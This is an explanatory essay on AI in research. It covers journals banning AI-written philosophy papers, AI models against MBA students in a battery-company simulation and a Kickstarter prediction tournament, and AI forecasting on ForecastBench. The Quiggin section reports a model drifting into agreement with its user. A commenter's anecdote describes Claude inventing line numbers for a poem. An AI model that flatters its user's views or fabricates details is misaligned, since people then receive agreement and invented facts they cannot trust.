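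A paper's acceptance also doesn't guarantee that anyone checked its details. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics institute, discusses a published medical ethics commentary that contained several false citations. According to Arandjelović, who wrote about the case, the reviewers, editors and readers all seem to have missed them.

Goldstein was unusually open about using AI, but philosophers now use it fairly often in published work. In *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He warns that the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms he is willing to accept. Suppose, for example, that a detector flags 12% of all papers, including every paper that used AI. If it also flags 1% of the papers that didn't use AI, the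 true share is about 11%. If it flags 5% of them, the true share is about 7%.

AI may have only tidied the English in some of the papers in Noichl's 12%, while others may depend on AI as much as Goldstein's does. A detector that analyzes only the text can't show whether the ideas came from a person or from AI.

### Why the journal banned AI-written articles

On 24 August, 11 days after Goldstein's post, Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* would no longer publish AI-authored articles. Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University, an associate editor of the journal and a co-author of *Beyond Verdicts*, announced the policy. According to the announcement, academic journals have at least two functions, spreading new knowledge and identifying talented researchers. There are many other ways to share knowledge, but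 few ways to show that a researcher is talented, meaning roughly able to do the work alone or with other researchers.

The journal's reason for the ban would still apply if Claude wrote better philosophy than most professors, so the ban isn't evidence that the editors were unhappy with the quality of Goldstein's article. Chess tournaments similarly ban computer assistance although computers play far better than any person, because the point of a tournament is to find out which people play well.

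Goldstein cares more about the other function. He wrote that his aim is to discover new and important truths, and he thinks using AI well leads to more of them. After the ban he commented that "AIs can now do philosophy", that researchers have a duty to use every available resource to produce their best work, and that AI research shouldn't be confined to niche journals.

The disagreement is partly about whether philosophers would find a good AI-written article wherever it appeared, in which case the ban would do very little harm. But philosophers rely on leading journals to choose what is worth reading, and that choice matters more as AI makes papers easier to write. A strong article on a personal website could easily go unread.

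Another leading journal, *Ethics*, announced a policy in December 2025 that bars AI authorship for a different reason, which is that an AI system can't take responsibility for a paper. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, authors may use some AI-generated content if they disclose which tools they used and how. A heavily supervised paper like Goldstein's is a difficult case for this policy, because he did take responsibility for it.

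Any such rule depends heavily on authors' honesty. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, argues that disclosing substantial help from AI damages an author's reputation, which gives authors a reason to keep quiet. He and Bu (2025) studied about 75,000 papers across many academic fields and found that only 76 disclosed the use of AI. The philosopher Eli Alshanetsky worries that if journals require human authorship but can't verify it, editors would have to rely on pledges and on their own sense of what sounds human. Authors whom they already trust would then have an advantage, which would undermine anonymous review.

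### What philosophers say about the models

Philosophers used to be much less interested in these tools. Andre Ye and three colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) and found that they generally didn't consider language models useful for serious thinking. The researchers thought this was because the models lacked a sense of self (memory, beliefs and consistency) and initiative (curiosity and a willingness to raise points unasked).

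Researchers now use tests such as ACCoRD to measure models' consistency, and philosophers increasingly use models to draft papers as well as to discuss them. Models' initiative seems to have changed less. Goldstein brought the thesis to Claude, and philosophers who report good experiences usually describe starting with their own idea.

In *Ravens and robots* (John Q, 2026), the decision theorist John Quiggin describes using OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the literature and writes long reports, to produce a paper on a puzzle by the philosopher Carl Hempel. Seeing a black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. But that claim is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", which seeing a white shoe seems to support. So a white shoe should also be evidence that all ravens are black, which sounds absurd.

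Most philosophers who have written about the puzzle accept the conclusion but say the evidence is extremely weak. Quiggin disagreed. In a world with one raven and one shoe, whose colours are independent, seeing the shoe gives you no evidence about the raven's colour.

A small example shows why both sides are partly right. Suppose there are 100 objects, including ten ravens and 45 things that are neither black nor ravens. You think it equally likely that all the ravens are black and that exactly one is white. If you pick something at random from the non-black objects and it turns out to be a shoe, your confidence that all ravens are black should rise from 50% to about 50.5%, because you had a 1 in 46 chance of picking the white raven if there was one. But if you pick a shoe first and then notice that it's white, your confidence should stay at 50%, since the shoe would be white whether or not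 there was a white raven.

Quiggin concluded that nobody can work out how far evidence supports a claim without some model of the world. The example fits, since the right answer depends on how you came across the shoe.

Deep Research showed Quiggin that his objection wasn't new, since the statistician I. J. Good had published a more complicated version in the 1960s. It also found references in a part of the field he knew less well, and defended the majority view vigorously enough that he refined his own. Eventually, though, its answers came to agree with his view, which he says is usual with language models.

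Quiggin may well be right about the ravens, but the model's agreement adds little support, because the model tends to end up agreeing with its user. The same caution applies to any paper in which a person supplies the thesis and a model builds the case for it. Quiggin has no plans to submit his paper, so no referee has tested it. More broadly, he observes that it is now fairly easy to turn an idea, original or not, into a working paper that looks like a standard one.

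Lazar makes a similar point in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (Weinberg, 2026), the announcement of a book series he edits. He says that AI systems can "one-shot" a superficially plausible philosophy paper, meaning write one from a single request.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog places current models between most undergraduates and doctoral students. Goldstein rates Claude slightly higher, comparing it to a supervised PhD student. Both can be right, because a student who couldn't yet publish alone may well publish with a professor who chooses the thesis and fixes the errors. Both are judgments rather than measurements, and they describe finished texts better than the ability to think of a good question.

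Many readers of Goldstein's article complained that it was wordy, complicated and clumsy. Svensson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, replies that philosophers wrote that way long before AI. Others complain that AI only repeats old ideas in new words, and Svensson responds that few philosophers can honestly claim to have had a completely new idea. This is a fair defence of publishing modest papers, but it helps less in judging whether AI could write an excellent one, because originality matters most in excellent papers.

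Difficult passages in AI-written text cause a subtler problem. One commenter on Daily Nous asked Claude to continue a half-written paper and sometimes couldn't follow the reasoning. The commenter would have assumed that a human author's passage made sense and kept working at it, but couldn't tell whether Claude's would be worth the effort. Another reader described the same experience.

Other reports conflict. The philosopher Matthew Braham had Claude mark 49 short answers to an exam question and thought it did better than Braham had, because a tired human marker misses things and favors neat handwriting. Another commenter asked Claude to find a couplet from a famous epic poem. Claude named several wrong sources and, when told the right one, invented the line numbers. Neither task involved much philosophical argument, and a few anecdotes can't establish how often models make such mistakes.

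### Schwitzgebel's case for human authors

Eric Schwitzgebel, who led the experiment with Dennett's answers, thinks philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but he argues that readers have limited time and expertise, so they need evidence about which arguments are worth their attention. Knowing that an expert wrote a text gives them some of that evidence, and would even if a model had produced exactly the same words.

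Schwitzgebel also thinks human experts currently reason better than language models. An expert's choice of words reflects distinctions that the expert may not be aware of making. For example, an ethicist might write that a promise "gives a reason" to act where a model would write that it "creates an obligation". The ethicist may have chosen the weaker phrase because of long familiarity with cases in which a promise doesn't bind.

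This is why he doesn't think having an expert check a model's draft is enough. People reading a finished sentence tend to accept a word that is roughly right, whereas the person writing it has to search for the word. Goldstein's method is open to this objection, since he approved drafts and edited only some of the writing. However, Schwitzgebel doesn't reject every use of language models in philosophical writing.

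His argument works best for an email or an unpublished draft, where readers have little else to go on. Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it matters much less whether a human wrote the paper. A commenter called Grumpy Logician disagreed, because papers vary a lot in quality even in the best journals and the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than the referees. On that view, the author's judgment that the argument works is valuable evidence, and an AI-written paper comes with less of it.

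Miller answered that this is a reason to prefer a philosopher one already respects. It gives much less reason to prefer a paper by an unknown person to one by an AI system.

The claim that experts reason better could also stop being true as models improve. If a future model's arguments held up more often than a typical professor's, knowing that the model had written a paper would be a reason to read it. Such an improvement wouldn't weaken the journal's reason for its ban.

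### Kaufman's objections and the replies

Dan Kaufman, a retired philosopher, objects to AI-written philosophy on more basic grounds in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. He mainly rejects the idea that the purpose of philosophy is to accumulate important truths, so that it doesn't matter how philosophers reach them. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia, that theories keep returning after supposedly being refuted, and that philosophers will never agree on a growing collection of truths.

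One commenter thought this was a selection effect. Philosophers once argued about whether matter is made of atoms, what motion is and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. These questions moved into the sciences once people could answer them, so the questions still called philosophical are the unsettled ones.

Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers accumulate results even when they don't agree on truths. For example, they know that behaviourism, the theory that mental states are just tendencies to behave in certain ways, has trouble accounting for Hilary Putnam's "super-spartans", imaginary people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Much of philosophy consists of testing claims against objections like this one and trying out revised versions. Jimenez-Cordero thinks AI is bound to excel at this, because the work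 is largely mechanical and the number of combinations is enormous.

This is probably the best argument for expecting AI to make a large contribution, but Drucker and Mahowald's counterexample game is evidence against calling the work "mechanical". The models in that study produced huge numbers of objections and revisions, and the definitions mostly got longer. Better models may do this well, but only if they can also tell which objections matter.

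Kaufman also argues that beauty, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions, which software lacks. A commenter called Roger of Invisible America accepted that a machine can't supply first-person experience, but pointed out that libraries and logical notation have changed philosophy a great deal without understanding anything. Models can also draw on what people have written about their experiences, much as a historian can write well about a plague without having lived through one.

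Another commenter then reported that Pangram, an AI detection program, had classified Roger's whole reply as AI-generated. Roger neither confirmed nor denied this, and answered that where a text came from doesn't make any of its sentences false or inferences invalid. That is correct, and Schwitzgebel would agree, but it doesn't answer his point that readers with little time may reasonably want to know where a text came from before deciding whether to read it.

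Kaufman also objects to philosophers working alone with a chatbot, because he thinks that conversation with colleagues is an essential part of philosophy and that handing research tasks to AI takes paid work away from graduate students. Another commenter added that even if philosophy does aim at truths, philosophers may gain something from working them out that they wouldn't gain from reading a model's answer. These are serious reasons to be careful about how philosophers use AI, but they would apply however good the models became.

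Kaufman compares philosophy to literature because a philosopher's work expresses a particular person's history and outlook. One commenter responded by asking what makes *Elbow Room*, Dennett's book on free will, valuable. If its value lies in the process by which Dennett came to write it, AI can't do philosophy. But if its value lies mostly in its effect on readers, almost none of whom met Dennett, AI could do philosophy by producing texts of the same quality. The commenter thought current models definitely can't write such a book and guessed, with little confidence, that they wouldn't any time soon.

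## Business strategy in a simulation and a live tournament

A business decision eventually makes or loses money, so it can be checked against an outcome, unlike a philosophical thesis such as Goldstein's. Two studies published in early 2026 used such outcomes to compare AI models with people trained in business. In one, models ran an imaginary company for eight simulated years. In the other, they predicted which real ventures would raise the most money.

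### Running a battery company

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, about 80% of its revenue comes from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer technology that few customers want yet.

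Each year the player sets a sales forecast, a price and research spending in five areas, such as energy density and recharge time, for each of two products. That makes 14 numbers. Research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so a higher forecast allows more research. But if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, the player is fired and the game ends.

Suppose a player prices a battery at $20 and forecasts sales of 10 million, which allows $6 million for research. Raising the forecast to 15 million allows $9 million. If only 7 million sell, a player who forecast 10 million is 30% short and keeps the job, but one who forecast 15 million is 53% short and loses it. Players also lose the job after three straight years of losses, or if sales are more than 20% short of forecast for more than three years.

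Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts into sales of the old batteries whatever the player does, although research that lowers costs reduces the damage. Supercapacitors sell poorly until several years of research on the right features push them past a threshold, after which sales can grow very fast. A player who ignores them ends up with a shrinking company. One who invests everything in them too early loses the income from the old product, and one who spreads research over too many features makes little progress in any. The best results usually come from keeping the old business profitable while making small, early and steady investments in the new one.

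### How the researchers scored each run

The instructions don't tell players whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth. Allen and McDonald measured all three, using the final year's revenue from supercapacitors for growth. They left that amount out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice. They rescaled each measure so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the three.

This invented example compares a manager who puts profit first with one who balances profit and growth. The figures are in millions of dollars, with rescaled scores in brackets.

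| Measure | Worst run | Best run | Profit-first manager | Balanced manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 0 | 200 | 160 (0.80) | 100 (0.50) |
| Total revenue | 500 | 2,500 | 1,100 (0.30) | 1,700 (0.60) |
| Final-year supercapacitor revenue | 0 | 400 | 20 (0.05) | 200 (0.50) |
| Overall score | | | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The balanced manager wins, but the profit-first manager would win if profit made up more than about 56% of the score and the rest were split equally among the other measures. The study's scoring also favours growth, because total revenue and final-year supercapacitor revenue moved together in the models' runs (a correlation of 0.76). A model that pursued only profit would get a low score even if it understood the simulation fully.

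For comparison, Allen and McDonald used the results of 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American university, who played between 2018 and 2025. They counted only each student's first attempt, which took one to two hours. The students were well-trained beginners rather than experienced executives, and they were taking a course that covered this kind of dilemma, which probably helped them. Eighty of them played in 2023 or later and could have used a chatbot despite instructions not to, but the conclusions were nearly the same whichever years the researchers included.

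### Why newer models did worse

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored far below the average student. Models from late 2024 and early 2025 did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the average student. But several models that are more capable, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below that average. Open-weight models generally scored lower than the leading companies' models.

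GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made good profits but neglected supercapacitors. In one run, GPT-5 decided to pause all research on them because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". A manager who accepts that argument every year, reasonable as it is in any single year, never has a new product ready when the old one declines. These models also tended to lose the job earlier, which lowered their total revenue.

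Allen and McDonald suggest that companies may be tuning models for coding, chat and science at the expense of planning under uncertainty. They ran two further tests that help assess this explanation.

In one test, researchers told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the old business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, and still did worse than the lighter models had without the instruction, so misunderstanding the goal can't be the whole problem. The instruction hurt o3-mini, which invested so heavily in supercapacitors that it often lost its job early.

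The other test used an easier mode in which players can't be fired. Most models' relative performance changed little, and GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits while neglecting growth. But GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came first, and o3-mini did noticeably worse than in the harder mode. Allen and McDonald explain that o3-mini had often done well because its cautious prices made it less likely to be fired, not because it invested heavily in the new technology.

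This makes a general decline in strategic ability much less likely. The public results page, *BBB Benchmark*, highlights the decline, but one of the newest models was the best at the version of the game that rewards investment more than it rewards avoiding dismissal. A fairer reading is that several leading models of 2025 were too reluctant to invest in an uncertain product, and at least one successor was less reluctant.

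### Whether the models knew the game

Back Bay Battery is a published exercise, and advice on how to play it is easy to find. When Allen and McDonald asked six models to explain the simulation and how to win it, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. To stop models from relying on memory, the researchers disguised the game. They renamed the company "EnergyCo", changed supercapacitors to "Quantum Storage Cells", and reworded the opening briefing. When they asked the same six models about the "EnergyCo" simulation, four gave made-up descriptions and two answered that they didn't know it.

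That check is weak because it tested only whether the models recognised an invented name. A model might still recognise the exercise from its old and new storage technologies, three groups of customers and research budget tied to forecasts. Showing models the disguised briefing and asking which teaching exercise it resembled would have been a better test. Remembering the solution could have inflated the lead that o3-mini and others had over the students. It can't easily explain why the newer models did worse than the older ones, because it should have helped the newer ones at least as much.

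The simulation also has no rivals who respond to the player. Foreign competition arrives on schedule, whatever the company does. Allen and McDonald acknowledge this gap. The study therefore tests planning under uncertainty but not another part of strategic reasoning, anticipating other people's moves.

### Ranking 30 ventures before the outcome

Csaszar and colleagues avoided the memory problem by running their tournament on live campaigns, whose outcomes were not yet known. They chose 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects they want to see made. All had launched after the models' training data ended and had goals of at least $10,000.

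GPT-5 turned each campaign page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words, leaving out the product's name and the amount raised so far. The models and people made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers publicly archived the predictions before the outcomes were known.

Models tend to make errors when asked to rank 30 ventures at once, so the researchers had each of the 19 models compare them in pairs. For each pair, the model read both summaries, wrote a short analysis and chose the venture it expected to raise more. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, in case it favoured whichever venture it read first. Each model made 870 comparisons, with every venture appearing in 58, and the number a venture won determined its rank.

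This example uses four of the real ventures and the actual amounts they raised, but the model's choices are invented. Four ventures give 4 × 3 = 12 comparisons, and each venture appears in six.

| Venture | Comparisons won | Predicted place | Amount raised | Actual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet-cleaning robot | 5 | 1 | $74,373 | 2 |
| Ring for controlling a computer | 4 | 2 | $481,926 | 1 |
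| App for connecting travellers | 2 | 3 | $35 | 4 |
| Basketball app | 1 | 4 | $15,600 | 3 |

The robot won five comparisons instead of six because the invented model mistakenly chose the basketball app over it when the app was presented first. The robot still ranked first because the model was asked about each pair in both orders.

The researchers compared each predicted ranking with the actual one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between the two sets of places. When there are no ties, it is 1 - 6D/(n(n² - 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in place and n is the number of ventures. Here each of the four ventures is one place off, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 - 24/60 = 0.6. The predicted ranking puts four of the six pairs (67%) in the right order.

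### What the models and people scored

The 346 managers each compared only three pairs of ventures. The researchers combined their answers into one ranking, so the tournament didn't measure how well any individual manager would have ranked the ventures. The three investors had MBA training and experience in fields such as venture capital and investment banking. Each ranked all 30 printed summaries on a recorded video call, without using any technology to help.

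| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The paper's introduction gives the best investor's accuracy as roughly 60%, but its detailed results give 67%, which is more consistent with a correlation of 0.45. The best model therefore led the best investor by about 12 percentage points, not 19.

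Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the managers' ranking is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). That result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold but meets the 10% threshold Csaszar and colleagues used. With 30 ventures, a single surprising campaign can change a correlation noticeably.

Picking the best of 19 models also probably overstates how good that model is. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 new ventures and no human participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 0.63, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored about 0.69. The top models did well in both tests, but the models' rankings in the two correlated at only 0.54, so the study doesn't reliably identify the best model for this task.

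The strongest models in other fields also did not always win. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI systems, and the smallest of Google's three Gemma models beat the largest. Across the 19 models, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, predicted foresight best and accounted for about a third of the variation. Scores on tests of coding and general academic knowledge predicted very little.

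### A simple rule that beats the investors

Almost all the successful campaigns in the first sample sold physical products. The eight ventures that raised the most money included a modular vacuum cleaner, a small milling machine and the computer ring, while most of the apps raised under $1,000.

A ranking that put every physical product above every app, website and piece of software, with the ventures in each group tied, would have had a correlation of 0.63 with the amounts raised in the first sample and 0.58 in the second. This rule is far cruder than anything an investor would use, but it beats all three investors, and in both samples it comes within about 0.1 of the best model.

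A rule chosen after seeing the results looks better than it would if chosen in advance, although the second sample reduces this worry. The models' success is still not trivial, because they worked from anonymous summaries and did somewhat better than the rule. But much of their advantage could have come from knowing which kinds of product do well in crowdfunding, which is useful but narrower than foresight about business in general.

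The instructions may have made this knowledge easier for the models to use. The prompt described the model as "an expert crowdfunding analyst". The managers' survey introduced the projects as startup ventures and told the managers they would choose the more promising one, though the question asked which would raise more from customers and donors. People could have noticed that the summaries had a section on why the founders were crowdfunding, but the models got a much clearer hint. Experienced Kickstarter backers would have been a better comparison group.

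### When the managers did better

For an investor, choosing the few big winners matters much more than ordering the failures correctly, so Csaszar and colleagues also measured *value capture*. This is the total raised by the five ventures that an evaluator ranked highest, divided by the total raised by the five most successful ventures. Choosing five ventures at random would capture about 19% on average.

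The managers' combined ranking captured 85%, about as much as many of the better models, while the best investor captured 50%. The managers' ranking was nearly useless for ordering mediocre projects but good for identifying the most popular ones. Someone with money for five projects would have done much better following the managers than following the investor with the best rank correlation.

This measure has a weakness too. The ring and the vacuum cleaner raised 78% of the top five campaigns' total, so the measure mostly reflects whether an evaluator put both in its top five. Different luck in one campaign could have reversed the result, so we should be cautious about claiming that the managers were either good or bad at this task.

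The outcome is also narrow. Money pledged over a few weeks measures what early buyers found attractive on a campaign page, not whether the founders delivered the product or built a profitable company. The tournament tests only prediction, whereas a manager who buys a company has to make the purchase work. And the people read summaries written by GPT-5 and never saw the photographs and videos that backers saw, which may matter when judging a physical product.

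In the Michigan Ross news article *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament*, Csaszar said he doesn't think the result matches the computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because chess has a world champion and nobody knows who the best strategic forecaster is. The three investors in the tournament were only current students or recent graduates of an MBA programme.

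### Whether a model helps people judge better

When Csaszar and colleagues averaged the tournament rankings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar calls this an "augmentation trap", in which adding a person's judgment makes a good model's prediction worse.

An equal average is crude, though, because it gives half the weight to the weaker judge. Giving the investor less weight might have avoided the loss, and the best investor could have contributed more by correcting the model on particular ventures. The researchers note that they tested only the combination of finished predictions, not people and models working together.

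In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) asked 348 participants to assess two start-ups and choose the one they expected to be more successful. Some could use a language model while deciding and others couldn't, and some people in each group had a time limit.

Using the model led people to consider a wider range of factors, though in less detail. They also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their reasoning. But the model didn't make them significantly better at picking the successful start-up. The time limit didn't significantly change their accuracy either.

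The experiment doesn't rule out that models help. If the groups were about equal in size and each person made one choice, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points either way, so an increase in accuracy from 60% to 67% could easily have gone undetected. The result does suggest that giving people a longer list of considerations isn't enough to improve their choices.

An earlier experiment points to a more serious risk, that polished writing can hide a bad decision. As Allen and McDonald describe it, researchers gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It improved their work on a range of tasks, but on a business case that required making sense of messy company data, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those without it. They also finished faster and got higher marks for their written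 recommendations, so an executive who judged the advice by its presentation would have trusted it more when it was more likely to be wrong. GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would probably handle the case better, but the risk isn't specific to GPT-4.

Models might help people more by finding options than by choosing between them. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared eight models with people at matching business problems to useful analogies from elsewhere. People missed many valid analogies but seldom accepted a bad one. The models found nearly all the valid ones but also accepted many that only looked relevant. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same kind of mistake when judging counterexamples to definitions. A strategist could ask a model for twenty analogies and discard most of them, if they can tell which ones to keep.

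### What the journal's editors conclude

The studies by Allen and McDonald, Kanis and colleagues, and Sen and colleagues all appeared in a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science* on whether AI can do strategy. In their introduction, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, argue that the question has no single answer because strategy involves several kinds of reasoning. Felipe Csaszar, who led the Kickstarter tournament, is one of the four editors. They describe four levels:

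| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if things continue? | A firm hires more staff because it expects sales to grow. |
| 2 | What happens if we do this? | A delivery company works out which customers buy only because they have a coupon. |
| 3 | What would happen if we did something we haven't tried? | Apple, having designed its own phone chips, considers doing the same for laptops. |
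| 4 | What new way of doing things would make this future possible? | Sam Walton arranges Walmart's stores to solve a supply problem. |

The editors think AI is already very useful at the first level. They cite another study in the issue, by Kumar, Qu and Tong, in which machine learning models predicted stock market reactions to company acquisitions better than human decision makers did. At the higher levels, they expect AI to remain a helper for the foreseeable future, with people still deciding which problem to solve and which comparisons are sound.

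The Kickstarter tournament clearly belongs at the first level. The battery simulation asks players to act as well as predict, but only by choosing 14 numbers a year under fixed rules. A player can't sell the company or decide to rent out batteries instead of selling them. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about the fourth level, which the editors consider among the most important for gaining an advantage over competitors.

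They also argue that companies will choose which decisions to hand to AI first by whether they can measure results often, limit the damage from mistakes, state clearly what they want and hold someone responsible, rather than by how capable the AI is. On this view, AI will set prices long before it chooses which company to buy, even if it is good at both. The editors compare this with automated trading, where firms gave decisions to machines once the machines had a measurable record of doing better.

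Other contributors to the issue are more sceptical. McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that although people describe breakthroughs in text, we can't simply search existing text for the next one. The editors report that Teppo Felin goes further and argues that AI can't do strategy at all, because it recombines patterns from the past while strategy requires reasoning about futures that don't exist yet.

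The tournament counts against the strongest form of Felin's argument, since models trained on old text predicted the success of new products. But these were mostly new examples of familiar kinds of product, and backers' tastes change slowly. Csaszar and his co-authors concede that the tournament task may not need the kind of theorising Felin has in mind. To test his claim, researchers would need cases where past patterns lead to wrong predictions, such as a business that succeeds although its industry expects it to fail, and they would have to identify these cases before the outcome.

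In a panel debate in the same issue, Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can do strategy if researchers make strategy verifiable. He wants ways to score strategic decisions so that AI systems can learn from the scores.

The hard part of this plan is choosing what to score. The editors themselves warn that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it, and the battery simulation gives an example. A board that judged its managers only by total profit might well have preferred GPT-5, which left the company with almost nothing to sell once the old batteries were obsolete.

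## Forecasting world events

Csaszar wants strategic decisions that researchers can score, and they can already score the predictions behind those decisions. A government that imposes sanctions expects them to change its neighbour's behaviour, and a company that builds a factory expects customers for what it makes. If forecasters state such expectations as probabilities in advance, anyone can score them once the outcome is known. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as professional forecasters, but nobody has shown that they are better.

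### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is a common measure of forecast accuracy for yes-or-no events. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between this number and the forecast probability, averaged over all events. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In this invented example, two forecasters predict three events.

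| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ceasefire lasts until June | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| The central bank raises interest rates | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| The prime minister resigns | No | 30% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.057** | | **0.272** |

The bold forecaster was closer on two of the three events, but one confident mistake made their overall score worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The score also gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

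### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks 500 questions in each round. Half are *market questions* from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The other half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from records of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Models make their forecasts before the answers are known, so, as Epoch AI notes, the answers can't be in their training data.

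ForecastBench compares models with 39 *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. It uses the median of their forecasts. In October 2025, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

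AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. If the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap like the one observed between them would arise by luck 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so there is still a fair chance that the superforecasters are better than those two.

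The AI systems did best on dataset questions, where they can quickly look up long records and work out how often something has happened before. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results for these questions. Market questions are more often about one-off events, and only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on them.

ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 - √Brier score), so higher is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. On 11 August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, a lead far too small to show that the AI is better.

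In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complained that the institute was comparing AI systems that were still improving with a two-year-old human result. The people and the newer systems also answered different questions. To allow for this, the institute compares each forecaster's error on a market question with the error of the market price. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100, so they beat it by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on the questions it answered.

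This is a reasonable adjustment, but it assumes that markets were about as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. It also makes scores from different months hard to compare. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave the superforecasters' index on market questions as 80.3. By August it was 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum author, attributes the fall to harder questions entering the pool, which lower everyone's index. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results don't seem to be out yet.

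### Forecasting with and without a market price

A model can copy other people's forecasts even if questions about the future are kept out of its training data. For each market question, ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before the deadline. The superforecasters saw this price too. A participant can therefore do well by repeating it, and Dominus calculated how well a participant would score that way.

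| Forecaster | Approximate Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models gained about 16 points from seeing the price, and would have done even better by copying it. Without it, they did little better than someone who knew nothing about the questions. But these models lacked the tools that competing systems use, so their score of 51.5 without the price is a poor estimate of what a good system could do.

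Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. With so many tests, a few entries would beat the price by luck, and after Dominus corrected for this, none did significantly better. However, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price when Dominus tested each separately. That is some evidence of skill, because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

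Beating the market price is hard partly because half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. This also makes it hard to tell whether a model is copying the price. Dominus reports that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices, but a good forecaster who ignored the prices would also come close to them on nearly settled questions.

A model can fairly use prediction-market prices, since a company or government can look them up too. But most strategic questions, such as whether a particular supplier will accept new terms, have no market, so a strategist needs to know how well a model forecasts without a price.

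### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that come closer to testing this. It gives all its own bots the same prompt, which contains the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of the news, but no market price. A bot that searches the web may still find one.

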